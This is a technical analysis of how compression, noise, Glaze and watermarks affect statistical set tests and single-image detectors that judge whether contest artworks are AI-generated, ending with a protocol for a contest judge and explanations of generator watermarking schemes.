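A gallery might have both the master file and the version sent through a messaging app for some paintings, but only one of the two for others. Matabuena, Félix and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesis testing for matched pairs with missing data by maximum mean discrepancy*, had the same problem with blood glucose measurements taken five years apart, because many participants never returned. They compute one MMD for the complete pairs and another for the remaining measurements, and combine the two in a weighted sum. They calibrate the paired part with random weights that respect the pairing, and the unpaired part by ordinary shuffling. Their p-value formula lacks the +1 terms, so an examiner using the method should add them.

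These designs also need a positive control, a change that the test should flag. For example, the examiner could have an image generator repaint each work in a different style and run the same comparison. If the p-value stays high even then, a high p-value for mild noise is little evidence that the noise had no effect. In the painting experiment, the rejections at SNR 2 and below are a partial positive control.

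Mukherjee and Chang report a single p-value per strength, which also depends on which works and which random noise the experiment happened to use. Repeating the experiment with fresh splits and fresh noise gives a rejection rate, but it takes many repeats to show that the rate is low. If the repeats were independent, 20 runs without a false alarm would still be compatible with a false alarm rate as high as 14%, and lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 such runs. Repeats that reuse the same 200 paintings are not fully independent, so even 300 would be weaker evidence than this about paintings in general.

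### Comparing human and AI works after damage

The published stress test compares human works only with other versions of themselves, so it can't show whether damage makes human and AI works hard to tell apart using CLIP.

The closest published evidence is *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (Asperti, 2026). The study compares paintings from the National Gallery of Art in Washington with 1,474 AI-generated paintings from 19 generators, including recent ones such as Midjourney 7 and Flux.2. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which embeddings vary most. Human and AI paintings largely separate along the top two directions, even though the method uses no labels.

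Asperti then degraded both groups in the same way, in one experiment by shrinking each image and enlarging it again to the 336 by 336 pixels that this version of CLIP accepts. The table gives the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original and degraded images, where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction.

| Shrunk to | AI paintings | Human paintings | Separation along the original two directions |
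|---|---|---|---|
| 112 × 112 | 0.86 | 0.87 | Largely intact |
| 48 × 48 | 0.72 | 0.67 | Weaker, but many AI works still stand apart |
| 24 × 24 | 0.63 | 0.56 | Mostly gone |

Converting the images to greyscale moved the embeddings about as much as shrinking them to a size between 168 and 112 pixels, and the groups mixed only slightly more than before. In another experiment, a simple classifier using CLIP embeddings of random crops reached 51.6% accuracy, close to guessing, when the crops had a side 10% as long as the image's shorter side. Accuracy rose to 76.3% with 20% crops and 94.3% with 40% crops.

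These results are encouraging for the semantic test, because the separation persists after a serious loss of detail, but they don't replace a stress test of MMD. The two directions came from the undamaged images, so groups that overlap along them at 24 pixels could still differ in other dimensions. The severe settings also moved the embeddings of human paintings further than those of AI ones, so processing every file the same way doesn't guarantee that the embeddings change equally.

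Asperti also tested file formats by saving every image as a PNG and loading it again. The embeddings didn't change, and the study concludes that compression artifacts don't drive the separation. The test doesn't support that conclusion, because PNG is lossless and the reloaded pixels are the same as before, including any traces of an earlier JPEG save. The experiment therefore doesn't show that JPEG compression is harmless.

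A fuller stress test would run the comparisons below at several JPEG qualities. An examiner could first re-encode every file at quality 95, as Zhou and Wang did, then test qualities of 85, 70, 50 and 30. In the table, q is the quality under test.

| Case | First set | Second set | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression alone | Human works at 95 | Other human works at q | No difference |
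| Both groups degraded | Human works at q | AI works at q | Difference |
| Only the AI works degraded | Human works at 95 | AI works at q | Difference |
| Only the human works degraded | Human works at q | AI works at 95 | Difference |
| Mixed histories, same proportions | Human works, half at 95 and half at q | AI works, half at 95 and half at q | Difference |
| Mixed histories, different proportions | Human works, mostly at 95 | Other human works, mostly at q | No difference |

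When both groups are compressed to quality q, the drop in the rejection rate shows how much evidence compression has removed. If only one group is compressed, compression alone could cause a rejection, so the examiner should compare the MMD² with the value that compression alone produces at the same quality. For example, if human works at quality 95 have an MMD² of 0.20 against AI works at quality 50, but only 0.01 against other human works at quality 50, compression explains little of the difference.

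The MMD² can be predicted when two human sets mix compressed and uncompressed files. Suppose a share p of one set and a share r of the other went through the same compression, regardless of content. With a fixed bandwidth, the true MMD² between the sets is (p − r)² times its value for fully compressed against uncompressed works. If that value is 0.02, sets with 70% and 30% compressed files have a true MMD² of 0.0032, and sets with equal shares have a true MMD² of zero. A much larger measured value would suggest that file history is related to content, for example because one photographer supplied all the portraits.

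UMAP could make mixed file histories more of a problem, because it depends on which images are neighbours. Ramos and colleagues looked up the ten nearest neighbours of photographs in CLIP's embedding space, and 70% of those neighbours came from the same type of camera (smartphone or not) as the photograph itself. For DINOv2, a network trained on images without captions, it was 54%. Some of this match may arise because people photograph different things with their phones. But networks trained without captions also kept the weakest traces of processing, so repeating the ladder with DINOv2 would help check whether a result depends on CLIP's sensitivity to file history.

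### Converting strengths to a common scale

JPEG quality, SNR and SWR are different scales, so an examiner can't tell directly whether quality 50 is harsher than SNR 10. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts them on one scale. It uses the root-mean-square error, which is the typical size of the change to a pixel:

PSNR = 20 log₁₀(255 / root-mean-square error)

PSNR is measured in decibels (dB), and a higher value means less damage. For Gaussian noise, the root-mean-square error is the standard deviation of the noise. This equals the standard deviation of the picture's pixels divided by the SNR. If the pixels have a standard deviation of 60 on the 0-to-255 scale, an SNR of 10 gives noise with a standard deviation of 6 grey levels and a PSNR of 32.6 dB.

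The right pixel standard deviation depends on the pictures. Asperti measured it within each image and colour channel, and the average over the three channels is about 58 for the AI paintings and 43.5 for the museum paintings. The table shows both conversions. Neither accounts for software limiting pixel values to between 0 and 255, which slightly reduces the error at the strongest settings.

| SNR | PSNR if pixel standard deviation is 60 | PSNR if it is 43.5 | Styles the test flagged |
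|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40.5 dB | 43.3 dB | None |
| 20 | 38.6 dB | 41.4 dB | None |
| 15 | 36.1 dB | 38.9 dB | None |
| 10 | 32.6 dB | 35.4 dB | None |
| 5 | 26.5 dB | 29.3 dB | None |
| 3 | 22.1 dB | 24.9 dB | Renaissance |
| 2 | 18.6 dB | 21.4 dB | All three |
| 1 | 12.6 dB | 15.4 dB | All three |

The difference between the two PSNR columns matters when an examiner degrades human and AI works together. At the same SNR, the higher-contrast AI pictures would receive noise about a third stronger than the museum paintings. The test would then create a difference between the groups unrelated to who made the pictures. Setting the noise in grey levels or by PSNR avoids this.

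On the common scale, the four noise levels in Zhou and Wang's audit, from 0.01 to 0.30, correspond to about 40, 26, 20 and 10.5 dB. The detector score that reversed direction for Stable Diffusion had already done so at 26 dB. That is roughly SNR 5, where Mukherjee and Chang's test flagged none of the three styles.

A grid watermark can be measured on the same scale, but PSNR doesn't show how unevenly it changes the picture. Suppose the grid lines cover a tenth of the image and brighten the pixels beneath them by a fixed amount. With a pixel standard deviation of 60, the lines are about 20 grey levels brighter at SWR 10 and about 200 levels brighter at SWR 1. In both cases, nine tenths of the picture is unchanged, while noise of the same overall strength changes every pixel. This may explain why the grid affected the test less than noise did.

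Distortions with the same PSNR can affect a neural network differently. For this reason, *ML-CLIPSim* (2026) builds a training set by pairing different distortions of the same image that have close PSNR values, for example within half a decibel. An examiner could match noise, a grid and JPEG compression by PSNR in the same way, then measure how far each moves the embedding.

Asperti searched for small, smooth changes that would push AI-generated paintings along the main direction of variation in CLIP's space. Four examples moved by 0.21 to 0.47 along that direction, one of them from 0.03 to 0.43, although no pixel changed by more than 5% of the full range and the pictures looked almost the same. A change that small has a PSNR of at least 26 dB, so its pixel error is no more than about that of noise at SNR 5. Passing a stress test with random noise therefore doesn't show that a detector can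 withstand changes an entrant designs to fool it.

### Is SNR 10 typical of real files?

Mukherjee and Chang describe an SNR or SWR of 10 or more as typical of real-world degradation, but they give no measurements of real files to support this. Their conclusion depends heavily on this claim, because p-values start to fall not far below that level.

Noise at SNR 10 looks like light grain and leaves the picture easy to recognise, so many files are plausibly less damaged than that. But SNR describes only one kind of damage. Messaging apps shrink and compress images, and neither operation adds independent noise to each pixel. JPEG errors depend on the picture, so a densely textured canvas loses more than a smooth one at the same quality setting. A slight crop or tilt can produce a very low PSNR while barely changing how the picture looks. A phone photograph of a screen combines several of these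 changes with new colours and reflections.

The effect of noise also depends on the image's size. CLIP shrinks the small human images in AI-ArtBench only slightly, so if the noise was added at their original size, nearly all of it reached the network. Shrinking a scan 2,240 pixels wide to CLIP's 224 averages roughly a hundred pixels into one and cuts independent noise to about a tenth, so SNR 3 in the file becomes about SNR 30 at the network's input. Grain in a large scan could therefore do less harm than the table suggests, but thick watermark lines don't average out in this way.

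The judge can measure the damage directly by sending documented paintings through the same messaging app as the entries. The judge then shrinks each original and its returned copy to the network's input size, aligns them, and computes the PSNR between them. The judge should also measure how far the embeddings moved, because the test uses the embeddings.

### A protocol for the contest judge

The judge's 30 reference works are too few for a good stress test, so the judge would add documented paintings by comparable artists and AI imitations of their work, ideally 200 of each. The procedure would then be:

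1. Fix the embedding, bandwidth, number of works and tolerance before looking at any results. Run everything on the raw embeddings, and repeat with UMAP only if the real comparison will use it.
2. Bring all the files to the same size and re-encode them at JPEG quality 95.
3. Prepare the JPEG ladder of 85, 70, 50 and 30, and add noise and grid versions with matching PSNR. Include copies that have been through the messaging app.
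4. For false alarms, alter a random half of the human works and compare it with the untouched half. Use 30 works per set to match the real case, then repeat with larger sets to see when the test begins to flag the damage.
5. For missed differences, run the comparisons between human and AI works at each strength, with both groups degraded and with only one degraded. Add the mixed file histories if the real sets contain them.
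6. Measure the size of the shift on the original–copy pairs, using D and swaps within pairs.
7. Repeat each comparison several hundred times with new splits and new noise. Report the rejection rate and the range of MMD² alongside the number of works and the PSNR.

If the test flagged 1% of the comparisons between human works and 97% of those between human and AI works at quality 50, the judge could use it on files with that much damage. If it flagged 1% of the human comparisons but only 20% of the human-AI ones, the false alarm rate would be low mainly because the test rarely flagged anything. If it flagged 60% of the human comparisons, the judge would need to match the files better before running it on the entries.

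## Checking how single-image detectors hold up on degraded artwork

A test of the whole set of entries can pass every stress test and still miss three generated pictures among 30. To look for those three, the contest judge would run a single-image detector on each entry. The judge then needs to know how often the detector flags human art and how often it misses generated art when the files are as damaged as the entries. Most studies of damaged files report only one of these error rates, or don't report on art separately.

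### Commercial detectors on compressed and noisy art

Ha and colleagues ran an early test devoted to art. They collected 280 human works in seven styles, including oil painting, watercolour and anime. They made 350 AI images in the same styles with five generators, including Midjourney v6 and DALL-E 3. The prompts came from captions of the human works, which kept the subjects similar.

On clean files, the commercial detector Hive flagged none of the human works and missed 3.2% of the AI images. Two competitors, Optic and Illuminarty, missed few AI images but flagged 24% and 67% of the human works. Hive's actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 1%, or somewhat higher because many of the works share an artist.

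The table gives the percentage of AI images that each detector still caught after an alteration. The CLIP-targeted change is a small alteration computed to cause errors in CLIP, which many detectors rely on.

| Alteration to the AI images | Hive | Optic | Illuminarty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.83 | 98.85 | 95.31 |
| JPEG, quality 15 | 91.88 | 97.98 | 93.19 |
| Noise, standard deviation 0.025 | 88.73 | 52.63 | 61.43 |
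| CLIP-targeted change | 93.00 | 80.42 | 94.34 |
| Glaze, medium strength | 69.73 | 62.62 | 89.80 |
| Glaze, high strength | 67.56 | 58.00 | 89.22 |

All three detectors still caught more than 91% of the AI images at quality 15, which is very heavy compression, though Hive's miss rate rose from about 3% to 8%. Mild noise hurt Optic far more than compression did, reducing the share of AI images it caught from nearly all to about half.

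Ha and colleagues applied the compression and noise only to AI images, so the false positive rates on compressed or noisy human works are unknown. A detector that called every compressed picture AI would score 100% in the JPEG row. Illuminarty's 93% in that row isn't reassuring, because the detector also flagged two thirds of the undamaged human works as AI.

The percentages also leave out images with scores between 40% and 60%. Optic's 52.63% isn't a possible share of 350 images, so it must exclude at least some noisy images. Damage could push more images into that uncertain range, and a judge can't leave those entries out.

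Commercial detectors also change without notice, so the judge should record the date of every check. Ha and colleagues found that Hive became more resistant to another kind of alteration between April and June 2024.

### Glaze hides generated images more than it incriminates artists

Many artists worry that a detector will mistake their Glazed work for AI-generated art. Ha and colleagues could test whether this happens because they applied high-strength Glaze to the human-made works as well.

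| Detector | Human works flagged, clean | Human works flagged, Glazed | AI images missed, clean | AI images missed, Glazed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hive | 0% | 3.2% | 3.2% | 32.4% |
| Optic | 24.5% | 33.6% | 1.2% | 42.0% |
| Illuminarty | 67.4% | 56.9% | 4.7% | 10.8% |

Glaze created a small risk that Hive would flag human art as AI-generated and a much larger chance that it would pass a generated image as human. Ha and colleagues attribute this to training data. Glazed images are scarce online, and most are probably human work, because Glaze was made for artists. If so, the balance could shift as detectors are trained on more Glazed AI images.

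In a separate test with medium-strength Glaze, 13 expert artists missed fewer AI images than Hive did (9% versus 21%) but wrongly flagged more human works (24% versus 4%). If the judge learns that an entry was treated with Glaze, a "human" verdict from Hive is weaker evidence than usual, and an expert's opinion is worth getting.

### Comparing the noise result with the set test

Mukherjee and Chang measured noise by signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). In an image whose pixels have a standard deviation of 0.235 on a scale of 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.025 gives an SNR of 0.235 / 0.025, or about 9. Their set test flagged none of the three styles at SNR 10 or even at SNR 5.

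The set test showed no change at roughly the noise level where Optic missed almost half of the AI images, but this doesn't show that the set test is more robust, because the experiments measured opposite errors. Mukherjee and Chang added noise to human works and looked for false alarms, while Ha and colleagues added it to AI images and looked for misses.

The set test also compared paintings with copies of themselves, after fitting UMAP to both together, and this design pushes p-values towards 1. The human works in AI-ArtBench are 256 pixels wide, while some of Ha and colleagues' AI images were originally 2,048, so the same SNR in the file can mean different amounts of noise at the network's input.

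A fair comparison would run both tools on the same human and AI works, with the same noise added, and report each tool's false alarms and misses.

### Thresholds fixed on clean files

Khan and Jion chose detection thresholds on clean images and kept them when they damaged the files. Choosing a new threshold for each kind of damage can make a detector look more robust than it is. They tried a strict threshold that flags about 1% of real images, a balanced one that maximises the detection rate minus the false positive rate, and one that maximises F1, a score combining the share of AI images a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct.

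The table shows accuracy on photographs for their convolutional neural network (CNN), their vision transformer and a hybrid of the two. Half of the images were real, so guessing would score 50%.

| Damage | CNN | Transformer | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 92.9% | 91.9% |
| JPEG, quality 95 | 87.9% | 91.2% | 89.8% |
| JPEG, quality 85 | 79.3% | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 70.7% | 89.4% | 87.5% |
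| JPEG, quality 60 | 61.5% | 88.4% | 85.1% |
| Blur, standard deviation 3 pixels | 56.7% | 78.8% | 66.9% |
| Shrunk to half size | 56.4% | 80.5% | 62.3% |

The CNN lost more than five percentage points of accuracy at compression quality 95, which barely changes how a picture looks. Shrinking images lowered accuracy more than any of the compression settings, and messaging apps usually both shrink and compress images. Accuracy alone doesn't show which type of error increased. A CNN at 61.5% accuracy might be missing most AI images or flagging most real ones, and these errors have very different consequences for an artist.

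The strict-threshold results are also doubtful. Khan and Jion report 88.4% for the transformer at quality 60 under both the strict and balanced thresholds, although those thresholds gave 85.3% and 92.9% on clean photos. Identical results are unlikely, so one figure is probably a copy of the other.

For art, they describe compression and shrinking as "largely benign" and blur as the main cause of failure, but give no figures. They do give figures for undegraded art, and these are sobering. The counts below follow from their reported accuracy and F1, assuming the 195 validation images have the same ratio of AI to human pictures as the whole collection (108 to 87).

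| Model | Strict: AI art caught | Strict: human art flagged | Balanced: AI art caught | Balanced: human art flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 53 of 108 | 1 of 87 | 88 of 108 | 10 of 87 |
| Transformer | 27 of 108 | 1 of 87 | 90 of 108 | 7 of 87 |
| Hybrid | 28 of 108 | 1 of 87 | 95 of 108 | 7 of 87 |

The hybrid's accuracy on art is 89.7%, but at that threshold it flags 8% of human pictures as generated. With false alarms held near 1%, the hybrid and the transformer each catch only about a quarter of the generated art. These figures are optimistic because Khan and Jion chose the thresholds on the same images they used to measure performance. With only 87 human pictures, a single one determines where the 1% threshold falls.

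### Do semantic cues explain the scores on art?

Khan and Jion report that all three architectures performed better on art than on photographs, with AUROCs of 0.901 to 0.907 for art and 0.747 to 0.759 for photos. They conclude that semantic patterns are more reliable than low-level traces, which would suggest that detectors handle damaged art better than the photo results imply.

Their results conflict on whether art is easier than photos. The AUROCs above are averages over three training runs. In the single run behind the accuracy figures, photos score higher, at 0.975 to 0.982, compared with 0.905 to 0.937 for art. The two sets of photo results can't have come from equally good detectors. A detector that classifies 93.3% of a balanced set correctly must rank at least 87% of the possible pairs of one AI and one real image in the right order, so its AUROC can't be 0.76.

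Another problem with the art collection, which Khan and Jion acknowledge, is that all the AI images come from one source and all the human-made ones from another. A detector could therefore score well by recognising the source, for instance through differences in file format, without learning anything about how people or generators make pictures.

The comparison between architectures doesn't support the explanation either. If the CNN relies on local detail, as Khan and Jion say, it should benefit least from semantic cues. But it had the highest average AUROC on art, though by a negligible margin, and at the strict threshold it caught about twice as many AI pictures as the transformer.

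Other studies better support a narrower claim, that detectors based on broad visual features lose less accuracy when files are damaged. *RA-Det* (2026) compared UniFD, which uses CLIP features, with NPR and FerretNet, which look for local pixel traces. UniFD was more stable under mild compression and blur, though the study does not report results for art separately. Asperti found that human and AI paintings stay largely apart in CLIP's embedding space after a serious loss of detail. Neither finding shows that art is easier to classify than photographs.

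### Art from newer generators

The judge's files may be damaged, and they may also come from a generator missing from the detector's training data. Thakur and colleagues measured the effect of a new generator, using only art. They trained a simple classifier on the features of each of five networks, using human works and images from Latent Diffusion and Stable Diffusion 2.1. They fixed the thresholds, then tested the classifiers on 10,000 human works and 10,000 images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

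The CLIP-based detector did best. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on human and AI images, fell from 99.7% to 78.3%. It missed 43% of the new AI images but wrongly flagged only 0.2% of the human works. The weakest detector, a small CNN, missed 58% of the AI images and wrongly flagged 8% of the human works.

Performance varied greatly by style. The CLIP detector's balanced accuracy was 96.6% for ukiyo-e but only 69.4% for Realism, where it missed about 60% of the generated pictures. An average over all styles would therefore mislead a judge whose entrant paints realistic landscapes.

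The CLIP detector's AUROC was still 0.966, so it gave most of the new AI images higher scores than human works, but many of those scores fell below the old threshold. A lower threshold would catch some of the missed images, but the judge would need labelled images from the new generator to choose it and would have to recheck the false positives.

The low false positive rate may not hold in a contest, because the human test works came from the same collection as the human training works and had been cropped and shrunk in the same way. Thakur and colleagues didn't add compression or noise, so their results don't show what happens when a damaged file comes from a new generator.

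### Compression and blur in the 2026 benchmarks

Most newer tests of damaged files use photographs or mixed web images, and their results may not apply to art. When Ha and colleagues trained a research detector, DE-FAKE, on images made from photo captions, it scored 92% on similar images from the same generator but 50% when the prompts came from artworks.

*DailyBench* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 published detectors on images from seven recent generators, including FLUX.2, GPT-Image 2 and Nano Banana 2. The real images came from LAION-Aesthetics, a web collection selected for visual appeal, and the benchmark has no separate art category. The detectors averaged between 50% and 77% accuracy. Most tended to call images real. B-Free, for example, recognised 91% of the real images in the Nano Banana 2 comparison but caught fewer than 1% of the generated ones. LOTA had the opposite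 bias and flagged more than 90% of real images as generated.

Jiang and colleagues then retrained the detectors on images from a modern generator, Qwen-Image, and damaged the test files. The table shows accuracy for some of the detectors, including FPD, their own proposed detector. The blur replaces each pixel with a nearly even average over a 5-by-5-pixel square.

| Detector | Clean | JPEG 90 | JPEG 75 | JPEG 50 | Strongest blur |
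|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPD | 96.0% | 95.9% | 95.2% | 88.7% | 94.8% |
| LTD | 92.8% | 93.2% | 93.4% | 78.3% | 77.7% |
| DINO-Det | 92.6% | 93.2% | 90.8% | 82.5% | 91.2% |
| B-Free | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.4% | 85.1% | 70.2% |
| NPR | 89.0% | 88.6% | 77.7% | 67.8% | 87.5% |
| UniFD | 79.0% | 78.2% | 78.8% | 70.9% | 80.8% |
| ForgeLens | 76.5% | 83.7% | 70.3% | 54.9% | 51.3% |

Retraining helped a great deal. UniFD, for example, had scored 50% before retraining. But the most harmful kind of damage depends on the detector. Compression hurts NPR far more than blur does, and the reverse is true for B-Free. *TextRich* (2026) found the same pattern for NPR on images containing text, including commercial posters. Khan and Jion's finding that blur is the main problem for art may therefore be due more to their detectors than to the art.

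*RealHD* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) includes 55,045 real artworks, many from museums, and 144,833 generated ones. It does not report results by category, so the effect of degradation on the art alone is unknown. Across the whole dataset, its detectors had AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.999 on clean files, 0.57 to 0.77 at JPEG quality 90, and 0.44 to 0.59 at quality 50.

That is a worse failure than the one Thakur and colleagues found, because no change of threshold can help when AUROC is near 0.5. Part of the collapse may come from file formats. The dataset mixes PNGs with lightly compressed JPEGs, and compressing every image would remove any shortcut detectors had learned from that difference. Yu and colleagues also propose a detector that relies partly on the sensor noise in camera images. A picture painted on a tablet has no sensor noise, so that cue is poorly suited to digital art.

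Other recent detectors do better. *Learning Continuous Source Responses For Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) tested detectors on 20 subsets of AIGIBench, a general benchmark, keeping each detector's decision rule fixed. When JPEG quality dropped from 100 to 30, balanced accuracy fell from 91.3% to 74.7% for GAPL, an existing detector, but only from 92.8% to 90.4% for CuRe, the study's own detector. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) tested its detector, FOX, on 14 generators, most of them from 2025 and 2026. FOX's average AUROC was 0.934, compared with 0.825 to 0.888 for four competitors trained on the same data. AUROC measures how well a detector ranks AI images above real ones, so a judge would still need to find a threshold. Neither study's results are reported separately for art.

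These benchmarks suggest that a good current detector can withstand ordinary compression, but they don't give an error rate for paintings, so the judge has to measure one. For example, the judge could send 200 documented human works and 200 imitations from current generators, all similar in style to the entries, through the same messaging app, then run the detector on both groups with its threshold fixed. Dividing the share of imitations flagged by the share of human works flagged would then give the likelihood ratio, which is how much a flag should shift the judge's opinion.

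### When the detector and the set test disagree

The detector and the set test can disagree without either being wrong, since the detector classifies individual pictures and the set test evaluates a body of work. Suppose the detector flags 6 of the 200 human works (3%) and 110 of the 200 imitations (55%). It then flags 4 of the 30 entries, while the set test finds no difference between the entries and the documented paintings.

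The judge should expect about one flag if all 30 entries were human, 16 or 17 if all were generated, and about four if six were generated. With a fixed bandwidth, and taking 0.235 as the MMD² for a fully generated set, six generated entries would give a true MMD² of only 0.2² × 0.235, or about 0.009. Chance alone can produce values around 0.007 with 30 works per set, so the set test could easily miss the six entries without contradicting the detector's flags.

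All four flags could also be false alarms. With a 3% false-alarm rate and independent errors, about 1% of all-human portfolios of this size would have four or more, but this would be more common if the flagged pictures belonged to one series with an unusual texture. The judge should look at each of the four pictures, ask for the earliest files, sketches or layered working files, and check whether the detector also flags documented works in the same style.

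The opposite disagreement, where the set test finds a difference but the detector flags nothing, can arise when a generator is new to the detector. For example, Thakur and colleagues measured the Kernel Inception Distance, an estimate of MMD² based on features from the Inception network. It was 0.022 between human and generated Realist works, but almost exactly zero between random halves of the human works. The two sets clearly differed, yet the detectors missed most of the AI images in this style. File history may account for some of that difference, and it is also a possible explanation in the judge's case.

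Here the judge should first repeat the set test with matched files, and with human works that have been through the app. If the difference remains, they should test the detector on more generators. A clean result for all 30 entries is fairly strong evidence against the use of a generator whose images the detector usually catches, but almost none against the use of one it never catches, as B-Free's result with Nano Banana 2 illustrates. If the detector performs well on every generator the judge can try, a change in the artist's subject or style becomes a more likely explanation. Documented works from the same period would help to check this.

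Taking the more confident verdict is a poor way to decide unless someone has tested that rule on similar files. Ha and colleagues tested it by pairing Hive with one expert artist per image. On Glazed pictures, the combination was right 92.5% of the time, compared with 87.1% for Hive and 84.9% for the experts. On clean pictures, it was right 92.2% of the time, below Hive's 98.0%, and the false positive rate rose from zero to 8%.

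The detector and the set test can agree and still be wrong if both use CLIP or both are affected by the messaging app's compression. The judge could repeat the set test with DINOv2 and choose a detector that doesn't use CLIP. If the tools still disagree after these checks, the judge should report both results and treat the origin of the entries as unresolved until the entrant supplies better files or evidence of how the works were made.

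## Watermarks as a disturbance and as evidence of origin

When a detector and a set test disagree, a watermark can sometimes settle the question, because some marks identify the generator directly. But a watermark also changes the image file, so it may have affected the results of the tests the judge has already run.

### Invisible marks and single-image detectors

In *Are Watermarks Bugs for Deepfake Detectors?*, Wu, Liao and colleagues (2024) examined how invisible ownership marks affect detectors that aren't designed to find them. They added three kinds of mark to real and fake face images, then ran three trained detectors on the marked images. The table gives the percentage of fakes each detector caught, with compressed and noisy copies for comparison.

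| Change to the image | Xception | EfficientNet | CNND |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.8 | 52.7 | 27.9 |
| MBRS mark | 17.5 | 45.3 | 23.4 |
| FaceSigns mark | 10.9 | 38.6 | 23.1 |
| SepMark mark | 15.3 | 28.3 | 24.1 |
| JPEG compression | 32.2 | 99.9 | 18.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.0 | 82.6 | 0.3 |

Every watermark reduced the share of fakes that each detector caught, but the detectors still classified at least 98.4% of genuine faces correctly. Glaze had much the same effect on Hive, helping fakes pass without causing real pictures to be flagged. Wu and colleagues suggest that detectors respond to patterns typical of fakes and classify everything else as genuine, so a watermark that overlaps those patterns hides them.

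Watermarks can affect a detector differently from compression. EfficientNet called almost every compressed image fake, including 99% of the genuine ones, but watermarks shifted its verdicts toward genuine. Wu and colleagues also designed marks that make detectors more likely to be right, so the effect depends on the mark.

These detectors were tested on faces, not paintings, and missed about half or more of the fakes even without a mark, so a good art detector may not show a drop of the same size. If the judge knows that some files carry an ownership mark, the safest check is to run the detector on works of known origin with the same mark.

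A set test could also respond to a watermark if only one set carries it. *OF-SemWat* (Tondi, Costanzo and Barni, 2025) describes a mark that hides a written description of the picture in its pixels. Marked copies of AI-generated images have an average PSNR of 34.3 dB, about the same pixel error as noise at SNR 9 to 12. Mukherjee and Chang's test flagged none of their three styles in that range, but their design does not reveal small shifts, and a structured mark may move embeddings more consistently than random noise does. If the gallery has both marked and unmarked files of the same paintings, the judge can measure the shift directly.

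### Signatures and stock-agency overlays

Visible marks cause a different problem because they are more common on human works than on generated images. Artists often sign their paintings, and stock agencies put logos or grids over preview images. A detector trained on images with signatures left in might wrongly flag unsigned paintings and pass generated images to which somebody had added a name. Ha and colleagues therefore cropped signatures out of their human works.

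The effect on a set test depends on how much the share of marked works differs between the sets. Suppose 80% of the reference works and 10% of the entries have a visible signature, and that comparing signed with unsigned versions of the same kind of work gives an MMD² of 0.01. If the bandwidth is fixed and signing is unrelated to subject and style, the signatures contribute (0.8 − 0.1)² × 0.01, or about 0.005. Chance variation would probably hide this with 30 works per set, but not with 400.

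Mukherjee and Chang's grid experiment doesn't resolve this, because it didn't test whether overlays on human works alone change the distance to generated works.

The judge could crop the same margin from every picture, or cover the same corner in both sets with a plain patch. An AI retouching tool would be a poor way to remove a signature because it would fill the gap with generated pixels. An overlay that covers the whole picture can't be cropped out, so the judge should ask for a clean file. A signature doesn't prove that a human painted the picture, since generators trained on signed pictures sometimes produce signature-like scribbles.

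### How a generator adds a mark and a checker finds it

A mark is direct evidence of origin when a company adds it to everything its generator produces and to nothing else. Stable Signature, a method developed by Meta, builds the mark into the generator itself:

1. Engineers train one network to hide a string of bits in a picture and another to read them back. They keep the reader.
2. They choose a secret signature of 48 random bits.
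3. They adjust the part of the generator that turns its internal numbers into pixels until the reader recovers the signature from any image it produces.
4. To check a picture, they run the reader and count how many of the 48 bits match the signature.
5. They declare the picture marked if the count is above a threshold.

The threshold sets the false positive rate. If a picture carries no mark, each bit should match with probability one half. *AI-generated Image Detection* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2024) required more than 37 matches, which an unmarked picture would reach by chance about 3 times in 100,000. If compression damaged a few bits and 45 still matched, the probability of getting at least that many matches by chance would be less than 1 in 10 billion.

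That calculation assumes the signature was drawn at random, and it averages over all possible signatures. The false positive rate for a particular signature could be higher, because the watermark reader may output certain bits more often on certain kinds of picture. Guo and colleagues measured a rate of 0.00, to two decimal places, on four sets of 1,000 real images. An examiner would want the same measurement on paintings.

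A very low false positive rate matters when testing a portfolio. Among 30 human paintings, the chance of at least one false alarm is roughly 60% at a 3% false positive rate, but 0.3% at a rate of 1 in 10,000. That 0.3% rises to about 3% if the judge checks for ten companies' watermarks, so the judge should report how many checkers they used.

Two other methods put the mark in the random noise a diffusion model starts from. Tree-Ring places a ring pattern in the noise's Fourier transform. Its checker runs the generator backwards to estimate the starting noise, looks for the rings and gives a p-value. In Gaussian Shading, an encrypted message determines which part of the bell curve each starting number comes from. The numbers still follow a bell curve overall, and the checker estimates them to recover the message.

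Marks that software adds to finished images can be just as good evidence of AI origin if the key holder adds them only to generated images. The technique does not require this restriction. *Where is the Watermark?* (2025), for example, tests one scheme on generated images, photographs and 1,000 works from WikiArt.

### Marks that leave the distribution of images unchanged

Some marks are designed so that a set test can't find them. Yossef, Patashnik and Zamir (2026), in *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models*, mark an image by choosing which picture to release, without altering a single pixel:

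1. Generate several candidate images from the same prompt, for example 32.
2. Convert each one into an embedding, then into a short code. Each bit of the code records which side of a random dividing plane the embedding lies on, so similar images tend to share a code.
3. Use a secret key to give every possible code a score between 0 and 1. The scores look random to anyone without the key.
4. Release the image whose code has the highest score.

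To check an image, the key holder computes the image's code and looks up its score. Unmarked images score 0.5 on average. If all 32 candidates had different codes, the released image would score 32/33, or about 0.97, on average.

The method is called distortion-free because, averaged over all possible keys, it doesn't change how likely each image is to be produced. When the codes all differ, each candidate is equally likely to have the highest score, so releasing the top-scoring one is like picking a candidate at random.

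Choosing the code with the highest score needs a correction when candidates share codes. Suppose three of four candidates share one code and the fourth has its own. Choosing the higher of the two scores would release the fourth image half the time instead of a quarter. Yossef and colleagues instead divide the logarithm of each score by the number of candidates with that code, choose the code with the highest result, and pick at random among its images. They prove that this gives every candidate the same chance of release.

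A set test comparing marked and unmarked images from the same generator should therefore find no difference. The test should also separate the generator's images from human paintings as well as it would without the mark, because the mark doesn't hide or add any differences between them.

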